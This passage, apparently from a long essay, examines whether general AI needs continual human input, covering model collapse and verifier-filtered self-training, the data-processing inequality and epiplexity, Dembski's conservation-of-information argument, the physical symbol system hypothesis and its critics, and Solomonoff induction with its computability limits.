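Papers disagree about the answer partly because they define collapse differently. For Shumailov and colleagues, it starts when a model loses information about rare events. In their theoretical work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it only if the error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies models that train on one another's output, compares the error with what the same amount of natural data would have given. A model's error could stay within a limit and still be higher than it would have been with natural data, which would count as collapse under the third definition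 but not the second.

Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, tested something close to the first schedule above. At each of six stages they added one batch of new human text and had the latest model rewrite all the earlier batches. The share of real text fell from 100 per cent to 50, 33, 25, 20 and finally about 15. With ordinary training the models deteriorated, although the idealised calculation predicts convergence here. A likely reason is that the usual way of generating text overproduces whatever the model is already confident about, which adds a bias at every stage. When training ignored the tokens the model predicted most confidently, it took over 2.3 times more synthetic data to make the model collapse.

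Work from 2026 has mostly revised estimates without changing the basic conclusion. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) instead examines which synthetic data to generate. Its method profiles the tasks on which a model fails and generates examples that target them, with some added noise to push the model away from the answers it usually gives.

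"Human data" in these papers mostly means samples from P, and the equations have no term for who produced them. The distinction between human data and samples from P hardly matters for a model of human conversation, because only people produce human conversation. But if a model is trained to predict the weather, P describes the weather, and a thermometer can supply samples.

### Adding a verifier

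A model can also generate its own data while a separate verifier decides which examples to keep. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this arrangement in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier, which can be a person or another model, only accepts or rejects examples.

Their main theorem concerns a linear model with an unknown true parameter θ*. The verifier uses its own estimate of the parameter, θc, and accepts data points close enough to what θc predicts. Under suitable conditions, each round of generating, filtering and retraining multiplies the distance between the model and θc by a factor below one, apart from sampling noise. If the number of samples grows without limit, the noise vanishes and the model converges to θc. Without the verifier, the factor is one, which is the earlier result that the best copy of Q is Q.

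So a model that learns this way converges to its verifier's value, θc, which is the truth if θc equals θ*. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model may improve at first, because filtering removes some of its random error, and then level off or get worse as it takes on the verifier's bias. A stricter verifier makes the model converge to the same value faster.

Yi and colleagues then tried it on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round, a second network, the verifier, kept the tenth of the images of each digit that looked most real. They scored the results by a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The best filtered model reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degenerated badly. Verifiers trained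 on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weaker ones, performance plateaued early or even declined.

The strong verifier was trained on 60,000 real images and the generator on 500. By accepting or rejecting images, the verifier gave the generator some of the information from its larger training set, so the generator did not improve from its own output alone, although the result looks that way.

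The same holds for a third experiment, in which a small language model learned to summarise news articles. The filter kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with reference summaries. Performance rose over the first rounds and then levelled off. Without a filter, the model's scores fluctuated around their starting value for 15 rounds instead of collapsing. It is therefore safer to say that closed loops in general do not improve a model than to say that they make it collapse.

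These experiments again did not need a person in the loop. But the verifiers' knowledge came from handwritten digits and reference summaries, so the experiments provide little evidence about a machine that starts with no human-made data. They do show that when a model improves by training on its own output, the gain comes from the verifier's knowledge.

### What the data-processing inequality forbids

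A theorem from information theory explains why the gain has to come from somewhere. Suppose M is some fact about the world, X is data about M, and Y is anything computed from X without another look at M. The data-processing inequality states that

I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;X),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. A witness reports the result correctly nine times in ten, and a second person, who hears only the witness, passes the report on correctly nine times in ten. The witness's report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. The second person's report is right 82 per cent of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. No amount of intelligence or computing power would let the second person do better than the witness without looking at the coin.

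Y depends on M only through X, so X and Y together contain no more information about M than X alone. They also contain at least as much as Y alone, so Y contains no more information about M than X does.

Zenil's early version applies this to self-training. The first model learns from samples of P, and each later model learns only from the one before it, so it contains at most as much information about P as its predecessor. If a rare disease never appeared in the original data, retraining on model output cannot add its symptoms. Adding more models doesn't help if they learn only from one another, because the group still receives no new data from P.

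The inequality no longer applies in this form once any generation receives new information from the world. A measurement, an experimental result, or a verifier with its own knowledge gives the next model information about M that did not come through the previous model. The theorem does not specify what kind of source provides this information.

The inequality also creates a difficulty for the early paper's own remedy, which is to combine neural networks with symbolic methods that search for short programs or causal models behind the data. The paper suggests that these methods could produce new knowledge even from synthetic data, but the inequality covers every way of computing Y from X, including symbolic ones. A causal model extracted from old data cannot contain more Shannon information about the world than the old data did. If the remedy works in a closed loop, it must do so in a way that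 Shannon information doesn't capture.

### What computation can add

Computation can produce a useful answer without adding information in Shannon's sense. Consider a rule that returns 1 for exactly one of a trillion inputs and 0 for all the others. The rule determines which input that is, so anyone who has the rule already has all the information. But someone who can try only a thousand inputs will probably not find the right one. A computer that searches the whole list and reports the answer tells that person something useful, even though it adds no information about the rule. Zenil and co-authors use this kind of search to make the point in the September version of their paper.

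Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a definition. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They instead fix a time limit T and consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. For data X, they pick the program M that minimises

|M| + E[log₂ 1/M(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known. At the minimum, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that a learner with this much computing time can extract. The second is the part that looks random to that learner.

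Pure noise has almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes it as well as anything can. A repeating pattern such as 010101 also has very little, because it is too simple. Data with high epiplexity have a lot of regularity that takes a long program to describe.

On this measure, computation can create something to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. An observer with unlimited time needs only those rules, but one with limited time can do better by also learning how the objects that emerge behave and interact, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid. A model of those objects can be longer and richer than the rules that produced them. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned superhuman strategies from short rules and a short algorithm, without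 any human games.

Computation doesn't always help, though. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has almost as much apparent randomness as its length allows and almost no epiplexity, so there is almost nothing to learn from it. They also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner picks up, and that this structure may not be useful for a particular task. Their proof that data with high epiplexity exist relies on a standard assumption from cryptography and shows only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size.

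This does not help a model that simply imitates its own output. The model is itself a program that describes that output perfectly, so if it runs within the time limit, the output's epiplexity is by definition no greater than the model's length. A gain becomes possible when the process that generates the data gets more computing time than the learner that studies them. For example, a system might work on a problem for an hour and then train itself to produce the answer immediately. That helps only if the answers are good, and whether a system can judge this by itself is a separate problem.

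Computation can derive what follows from the information a learner already has, which is a great deal in mathematics and board games, where the rules settle everything. But computation cannot supply facts about the world that the learner's data leave open. For example, studying a map printed in 1990 will not reveal a bridge built in 2020. A general intelligence needs both kinds of knowledge, and it needs a signal from outside to get the second.

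### Must the information come from a mind?

The mathematician William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, goes much further. In "Why Intelligence is Necessary to Explain Nature's Functional Information", a January 2026 episode of the podcast *Intelligent Design the Future*, he said that his law of conservation of information shows that AI systems cannot become superintelligent by learning from themselves. He cited model collapse as early support, since the systems apparently still need to learn from what humans produce.

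The treasure-map argument is one application of this law. The calculation behind it takes one line. Let E be an unlikely success and A something that makes it more likely. Then

P(E) ≥ P(E|A) × P(A),

because "A and then E" is only one of the ways in which E can happen. Dividing both sides by P(E|A) gives the cap on the chance of finding the map. In Dembski, in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, the law is a statement of what cannot happen, like the law of thermodynamics that rules out perpetual motion machines.

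The inequality is correct but, as with the treasure map, it doesn't show that the helpful cause is a mind. Dembski's example on the podcast is that rain makes it certain to be wet outside, so rain is no more likely than wetness. This doesn't imply that someone sent the rain. To conclude that the cause is a mind, Dembski needs the further premise that only an intelligent agent can overcome such odds.

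Critics have made related objections for years. Devine argues in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design* that Dembski's law only restates the second law of thermodynamics. If so, it limits only closed systems, and neither a planet that gets its energy from a star nor a machine with sensors is closed.

Other objections concern programs that imitate evolution, which Dembski holds can only output information their programmers put in. In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, an online discussion of Dembski's 2025 monograph, Roy asks how programmers could smuggle in an answer they don't know. Another participant gives the example of a program that finds the shortest network connecting a set of points. The programmer may have tuned the program, but the same tuning produces a different answer for each set of points. A third participant says the information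 comes from the selecting environment, which in a simulation is the function that scores the candidates.

One more sympathetic participant suggests that Dembski may count any choice that biases a search away from uniform chance as an input of information. On that reading he has a point, since people do write the scoring function. But they are supplying goals and built-in assumptions, which gives no reason to think that a person has to keep supplying data or corrections. In nature, physics provides some of the bias. According to the same discussion, forces weaken with distance, so a change in one part of a body usually has little effect on the rest, and small changes tend to have small consequences. This makes a step-by-step search far more effective than it would be if every change disrupted everything.

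On the podcast, Dembski also challenged anyone who thinks language models are creative to ask one for a new theorem good enough to earn tenure. AI systems have since proved major new theorems, but the test was odd anyway, because a theorem follows from its axioms before anyone proves it. A proof therefore adds no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, whether a human or an AI produces it.

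*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* tries to close the gap by counting proof checkers and similar tools as human intelligence too, because people designed their rules. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, but it broadens "human input" so much that even a thermometer counts. The claim is then about who built the first tools, not whether a learner needs people to keep learning.

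## The case from physical symbol systems: a machine can have what intelligence requires

The arguments about cascading errors and model collapse concern how a machine could acquire knowledge, not whether a machine that had the knowledge could be generally intelligent. If it couldn't, AGI would be impossible even with human input. The best-known argument that it could comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture published in 1976, they proposed that a "physical symbol system" has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

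### Symbols, expressions and processes

A warehouse robot might store the record BOX-7 ON SHELF-2. In Newell and Simon's terms, BOX-7, ON and SHELF-2 are symbols, physical patterns that can be parts of a larger structure. The whole record is an expression, made of symbols that are physically related in some way, such as being next to each other. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. When the robot moves the box to a cart, one of these processes replaces SHELF-2 with CART.

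An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. BOX-7 designates a particular box if the robot can use the symbol to find and lift that box. An expression can also designate a process. The system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process, as when the robot reads FETCH BOX-7 and goes to get the box.

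Newell and Simon add that a symbol can designate any expression, that each process the machine can perform has an expression that designates it, and that the machine can create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions last until something alters or deletes them, and their number is practically unlimited. Such a machine can write new instructions for itself and then follow them. Every general-purpose computer comes close to meeting the definition, and Newell and Simon say they are not proposing a new kind of machine.

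### Two claims and the evidence for them

Newell and Simon use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Their standard for general intelligence is the scope of human action. A system meets it if, in any real situation, it can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

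Only the sufficiency claim matters to whether AGI is possible. If the human brain worked without symbols, the necessity claim would be false, but a computer might still be able to do everything the brain does.

Newell and Simon call the hypothesis an empirical generalisation, "not a theorem", and accept that it could be false. They compare it to the germ theory of disease, which guided doctors on what kind of cause to look for and was supported by what they found. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled operations, interpreted visual scenes and handled some natural language. Chess programs had progressed from making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity was that symbol-manipulating programs in psychology had successfully modelled how people solve problems, and that no rival theory was specific enough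 to test.

This evidence made sufficiency plausible but fell well short of establishing it. Each program worked in a domain that its programmers had analysed beforehand, so inferring general intelligence from many narrow successes was an extrapolation. The point about rivals is also weaker now, because neural networks are a very specific rival.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a more recent test of purely symbolic methods, a program without neural networks called AlexNot. The program attempts ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so programmers cannot write the rules in beforehand. AlexNot searches for short programs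 that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. This is some evidence that symbol manipulation can cope with unfamiliar problems, though most people can solve most of the puzzles. Case and Danger also gave the program pattern-matchers for concepts that nearly all humans share, such as movement and counting.

### The Chinese room

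The most famous objection to sufficiency is a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* by the philosopher John Searle (1980). Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which shapes to hand out in response to the shapes that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside take the incoming shapes to be a story with questions about it, and his responses to be answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running these rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

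Defenders of AI replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, no process running in him does, which the defenders deny. Neither side has an independent test for where the understanding would be.

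Another reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responds that some of the shapes he receives could come from the camera, and some of those he sends back could move the limbs, without his knowing it.

But the argument hardly affects whether AGI is possible, because Searle assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his target is the theory that a mind is a kind of information processing. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and a system that answered every question like a native speaker would meet that part of the standard even if it understood nothing. Searle also thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he allows that an artificial machine might think if it had the right causal powers.

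### Symbol grounding

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned Searle's worry into the question of how symbols could come to mean anything to the system that uses them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols, and access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

Harnad's solution is to connect some symbols to the senses. A system learns to pick out horses and stripes from the images they cast on its sensors. It can then build "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. He suggests using neural networks to learn the basic categories, which would make the system a hybrid of neural networks and symbols.

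Two replies limit what the grounding problem shows about AGI. According to the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson reviewed the main attacks on Newell and Simon's hypothesis and called the charge that it lacks grounding "erroneous". Newell and Simon's definition supports him, because it says a symbol designates an object only if it gives the system some access to that object. Harnad would answer that connecting symbols to objects correctly is nearly the whole problem of cognition. But he also says that grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. He sees no reason to demand that symbols have meanings of their own if ungrounded symbols produce all the performance engineers want, although he suspects that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

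Harnad's network learns from images paired with feedback about their names. People have to supply a name such as "horse", because it is a convention, but they don't have to supply the category. A robot that kept slipping on wet tiles could learn to tell them from dry ones without anybody teaching it the word "wet".

Language models have revived the dispute because they learn mostly from text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on connections between words and the world that people have already made. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests instead that the right patterns of words occurring together, if they have the right causes, are all the grounding a model needs. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report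 that some networks learn to use information about their surroundings when they predict words, without being trained specifically to do so. They traced the effect to the middle layers and found it in transformers, the design behind most language models, but not in an older design, the unidirectional LSTM.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding". According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several meanings, including links to perception and action, to the things that words refer to, and to communication. A model trained only on text lacks the first, even if it has the others. If *A Categorical Analysis* is right, such a model depends on people for its meanings because it learns from human text. That reason doesn't apply to a robot that learns from a camera.

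### Background skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligent behaviour rests on a background of bodily skill and common sense that nobody could write down as rules. An experienced driver doesn't consult instructions before braking. Writing more rules would not help, because people need further background knowledge to see when a rule applies.

The failures of early AI gave Dreyfus plenty of support. Harnad describes programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly until they turn out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Neely and Cole's teleporting cat is the same sort of mistake. Harnad attributes such failures to ungrounded symbols, while Dreyfus would have blamed missing background.

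The objection is strong against intelligence built from hand-written rules but much weaker against machines that learn. The robot arm that taught itself to move balls between bins acquired a skill nobody had written down, even though its learning algorithm was a computer program. Dreyfus later took a more favourable view of neural networks, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without a humanlike body and humanlike needs. Even if he was right, a machine that needs a body does not therefore need human data.

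### Brains and neural networks

Other critics object that the brain doesn't manipulate symbols. If they are right, symbol manipulation isn't necessary for intelligence, but it could still be sufficient. The objection is also hard to test because "symbol" can be defined very broadly. The article *Physical symbol system* points out that if almost any signal counts as a symbol, every brain qualifies. In *Physical symbol systems*, Newell (1980) treats it as a further hypothesis that his notion of a symbol covers the symbols people use every day.

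Neural networks allow a more precise test, since researchers can open them up and change what is inside. They represent a sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers with no visible symbols in it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether these vectors have a hidden symbolic structure. Simply adding up a vector for each word will not do, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. Their formula therefore pairs each word with its role:

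E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word, such as "cats", and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as subject. The operation ⊗ multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other, so "cats" as subject has a different representation from "cats" as object. W and b stretch and shift the result to fit the network.

McCoy and colleagues replaced the networks' own vectors with vectors from this formula. Ten small recurrent networks that had learned to reverse a list, reading it one letter at a time, still gave the right answer at least 99.98 per cent of the time. By editing the vectors, the researchers could also make a network behave as if it had read a different sentence, for instance one in which "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor. On GPT-OSS, an openly available language model from OpenAI, such edits had the intended effect about 90 per cent of the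 time. McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks are approximately symbolic. This gives some support to Newell and Simon's necessity claim, though not to its strict form.

The result doesn't show where the structure came from. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks show symbol-like abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics, and people made most of that data. Language models also train on trillions of words, while a human learner encounters an estimated 10 to 100 million. The networks that reversed lists needed no human writing, but people had chosen a task that was already about symbols. So these experiments show that a machine can learn to represent symbols without its designers building them in, but they don't show that it could invent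 them from raw experience.

### Simulating a brain

A separate argument for the possibility of AGI needs no theory of symbols. It has three premises:

- Premise 1: Physical processes in the brain and body produce human intelligence.
- Premise 2: A computer could calculate those processes, given enough time and memory, as accurately as their effect on behaviour requires.
- Premise 3: A system that behaves as intelligently as a person is generally intelligent.
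- Conclusion: Some computer program would be generally intelligent.

Newell and Simon mention an argument similar to the simulation argument and say their hypothesis goes far beyond it, because they also claim to know what kind of structure an intelligent system has. The simulation argument is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on that claim.

Premise 2 is about physics, and Turing's thesis about step-by-step procedures doesn't establish it, because a brain might conceivably do something that no such procedure can. But according to the biographer Andrew Hodges, whom Nilsson quotes in lecture slides on the hypothesis, Turing decided that the computable included all that human brains did, "however creative or original".

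The premise doesn't require an exact forecast of any particular brain. Tiny errors might soon make a simulation think different thoughts from the original, just as a weather model drifts from the real weather after a couple of weeks but still produces believable weather. In a related argument, Rapaport replies to Landgrebe and Smith that there is no generic brain to copy and that, since human abilities vary, an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range. It could also reach that range by different internal steps.

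Dualists, who think that the mind is not physical, reject premise 1. Searle accepts it but denies that a simulated brain would understand anything. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and he argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Like the Chinese room, this objection matters to premise 3 only if general intelligence requires understanding as well as performance.

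### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose argue that no program could reproduce what human mathematicians do. They rely on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent system F of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and that a program could write out. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a true sentence G that F cannot prove.

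Lucas argued in 1961 that a human can nevertheless see that G is true. If a person's mathematical mind were equivalent to F, that person could not prove G either, so Lucas concluded that the mind is not equivalent to F or, by the same reasoning, to any other program. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose contradicted premise 2 by concluding that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can calculate. He expected to find this process in a future theory joining quantum mechanics and gravity.

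The weak step is the claim that a human can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a reasonably strong F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent. If F described all of someone's mathematical reasoning, it would be enormously complicated, and that person would have no obvious way to check it for contradictions. Harnad, who rejects purely symbolic theories of the mind on other grounds, regards Gödel's results as largely irrelevant to the question.

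Even a sound version of the argument wouldn't help Neely and Cole, because it would apply as much to a program trained on every book ever written as to one that had no contact with humans. It would also apply only to computation, so it might not apply to a machine that used Penrose's unknown physics.

### Who organises the symbols?

Sufficiency and the simulation argument both support the claim that a generally intelligent machine could exist, but neither shows how a person or anything else would arrive at one. There are 2 to the power of one billion possible programs a billion bits long, and knowing that at least one of them is intelligent doesn't help to find it.

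Newell and Simon say that a large enough system "can be organized" to show general intelligence, but they don't say who would organise it. In their own examples, people did. Many of the basic mechanisms in their General Problem Solver, an early program meant to work across many kinds of task, came from records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. Simulating a brain could also bring in human input, since a copy of an adult's brain would include everything the adult had learned from other people. A copy of a newborn's brain would lack that knowledge, but it would contain whatever evolution had built in, and it would still need a world to learn from.

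Neely and Cole could therefore accept both arguments and still hold that people must do the organising. But they could not say that a machine cannot have the filters that human intelligence relies on, because a faithful simulation of a brain would have them. Their case has to depend on how a machine could acquire these filters, and it fails if a general procedure, such as Solomonoff's universal induction, could supply them without people.

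## The case from universal induction: Solomonoff's prior as a general learner

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general procedure for predicting how a sequence will continue. The abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* suggests that almost every problem of learning from evidence can be framed as this kind of prediction. In 1978, Solomonoff proved that the procedure's total error is finite for any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The procedure uses no labels, teacher or human corrections, so the proof conflicts with Neely and Cole's claim that such a learner's errors must accumulate.

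### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's theory treats data as a string of bits, and a hypothesis as a program that prints such a string on a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight.

The universal prior, M(x), is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, with shorter programs given more weight. Given the data x, the predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the fraction of that weight belonging to programs that output a 1 next.

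A toy machine with only four programs shows how this works:

| Program | Output | Length in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 for ever | 0000000… | 3 | 16/128 |
| B: repeat 01 | 0101010… | 4 | 8/128 |
| C: repeat 011 | 0110110… | 5 | 4/128 |
| D: print 0101, then 1 for ever | 0101111… | 7 | 1/128 |

Suppose the true sequence is 0101010…, and the first bit, 0, has arrived. Program A predicts another 0 and has 16 of the 29 remaining votes, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 55 per cent. The next bit is 1, so the learner is wrong and A drops out. B and D now have 9 of the 13 remaining votes and correctly predict that the third bit is 0, while C predicts 1 and drops out. B and D agree on the fourth bit. For the fifth, B predicts 0 with eight votes and D predicts 1 with one vote. The bit is 0, so D drops out.

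The full theory does this with every possible program. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe it as a combination of three old ideas: keep every explanation that fits the data (Epicurus), prefer simpler ones (Ockham), and update their probabilities with Bayes's rule. They also explain why it is better to average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by probability, than to use only the most likely one. Suppose a coin lands heads either a third or two thirds of the time, and the first possibility is twice as likely as the second. The more likely hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the correct prediction is the weighted average, 4/9.

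The theory also covers random processes. A program can calculate probabilities and then use further random bits to choose outcomes, so the hypotheses include noisy sources such as an imperfect camera.

### Why the total error is finite

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. If the true sequence contains no randomness, the learner makes at most K mistakes. Each time it predicts the wrong bit, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), because the true program is never eliminated. In the toy example, the true program was four bits long, so the learner could make at most four mistakes, and it made one.

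The proof for random sources is similar. Let μ be the true source, which assigns a probability μ(x) to each string x. Because the mixture contains μ with a weight of at least 2^(−K(μ)),

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

for every string x. This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms gives ln[μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2, whatever the length of x. The expected value of the left-hand side is the sum, over all steps, of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities for the next bit and the predicted ones. For a single bit, that divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. So the total expected squared error, over an infinite sequence, is at most

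(ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

If the source takes 100 bits to describe, the total expected squared error is at most about 35. Fewer than 3,500 steps can therefore have an expected squared error above 0.01, which corresponds to a probability off by a tenth, however long the sequence is. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives a version of this bound for log loss, which is higher when a predictor gives the actual data a lower probability. The average extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the source shrinks as data arrive. For the same 100-bit source, it is at most about 0.01 bits per symbol after 10,000 symbols.

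The theorem does not determine when the errors happen. A source might behave simply for a million steps and then change, and the learner would make many of its mistakes after the change. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, considers a system that has answered questions about algebra until its errors are very small and then gets questions about linguistics. It will do badly at first. The theorem allows for this because a source covering both subjects has a longer description, and therefore a larger error bound, than one covering only algebra.

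### What happens to the teleporting cat

Solomonoff's learner meets most of the conditions in Neely and Cole's cascade argument. Its sensors can be faulty, it considers every computable pattern, and it retains all its data, yet its predictions converge on the true probabilities.

Solomonoff's learner stores the camera's output, not an interpretation of it, so it would not record the half-seen cat as a whole cat that vanished. It gives some weight both to programs in which cats teleport and to programs in which cats walk behind sofas, and it adjusts their relative weights with each new frame. No person has to label the frames, because the next observation tests each program's predictions. Perfect memory does no harm either, since the learner judges every program against all the data and not against its own earlier conclusions.

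Neely and Cole reply that some higher-level pattern can always explain away a contradiction. This is true, but each such pattern takes extra bits to describe. If the rule that cats teleport only when nobody is looking adds 20 bits to a program, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the version without it. A program that adds an exception for every contradiction keeps getting longer, and the theorem limits how much all such programs together can distort the predictions.

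The theorem does not guarantee that the learner will identify the true program. If two programs always make the same predictions, no observation can distinguish them, and the learner may keep giving weight to the false one. This limits how much the learner can help with Neely and Cole's abstract examples, such as whether consciousness is computation. If the answer makes no difference to any observation, the learner can predict perfectly without finding it.

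The result refutes the cascade argument as a proof. None of the five steps involves a limit on computing power, so if they were valid they would also apply to Solomonoff's learner, where they are provably wrong. But his learner is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, so Neely and Cole could still be right about machines that someone could build.

### Observations and a computable world

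The learner needs a stream of observations because a universal prior contains no facts about the particular world it is used in. An experiment by Zenil and colleagues shows what happens without that stream. Their learner searched 11,250 simple rules for the one that generated a sequence of bits. It started with eight true bits and added one bit in each of 14 rounds.

When the new bits came from the rule the learner ranked highest, it predicted 64 further bits with 53.8 per cent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the hidden rule supplied a bit from a random position in each round, and to 100 per cent when the learner chose the bit whose value was most uncertain. In all three cases, the learner's highest-ranked rules fitted all the data it had accepted, so a good fit did not show that it was learning the hidden rule.

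The error bound also assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program could calculate its probabilities. Nobody knows whether the physical world meets this condition, although most accepted physical theories make predictions that computers can calculate to any desired accuracy. A weaker guarantee holds even if the source is not computable. Dominance applies to every hypothesis in a mixture on every possible sequence, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits, even if none of the hypotheses is true.

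### No computer can calculate the prior

Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print x. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything more, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine which of them will eventually continue. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer and add up the weights of those that have printed x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can calculate how far below M(x) it still is.

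Solomonoff wrote in the abstract of his 2009 paper, listed in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the theory's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". That is too strong, because the error bound holds for the exact prior and doesn't automatically carry over to a computer's approximation of it.

Computable learners can also have an error bound. A learner can start with any list of N sources whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and give each a weight of 1/N. If the true source is on the list, the same proof shows that the learner's total expected squared error is at most (ln N)/2, which is about 7 for a million sources. This learner is an ordinary program, and its errors provably do not cascade. But it isn't general, because it can consider only the sources on its list.

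### Putnam's argument and Legg's theorem

No computable learner can be completely general. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction, using the same kind of diagonal argument that proves the halting problem undecidable. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

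For example, suppose a predictor expects a 0 at the start and then always expects the last bit to repeat. The sequence 101010… makes every prediction wrong, even though its pattern is simple. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but another sequence would defeat that one. Random guessing helps little, because each bit in the sequence can be whichever one the predictor considers less likely. Solomonoff's learner avoids this problem only because it is not computable, so the sequence that would defeat it isn't computable either.

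In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg measured how severe this limit is. The sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it only has to run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also showed that slightly more than n bits are enough. Unlimited time, memory and data do not change this. Beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what mathematics can prove about such predictors.

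Legg's theorem gives some support to the idea that a powerful learner can't start from almost nothing. If a learner must succeed on every sequence of complexity up to a billion bits, its program needs about a billion bits. But the theorem doesn't imply that those bits must come from human knowledge.

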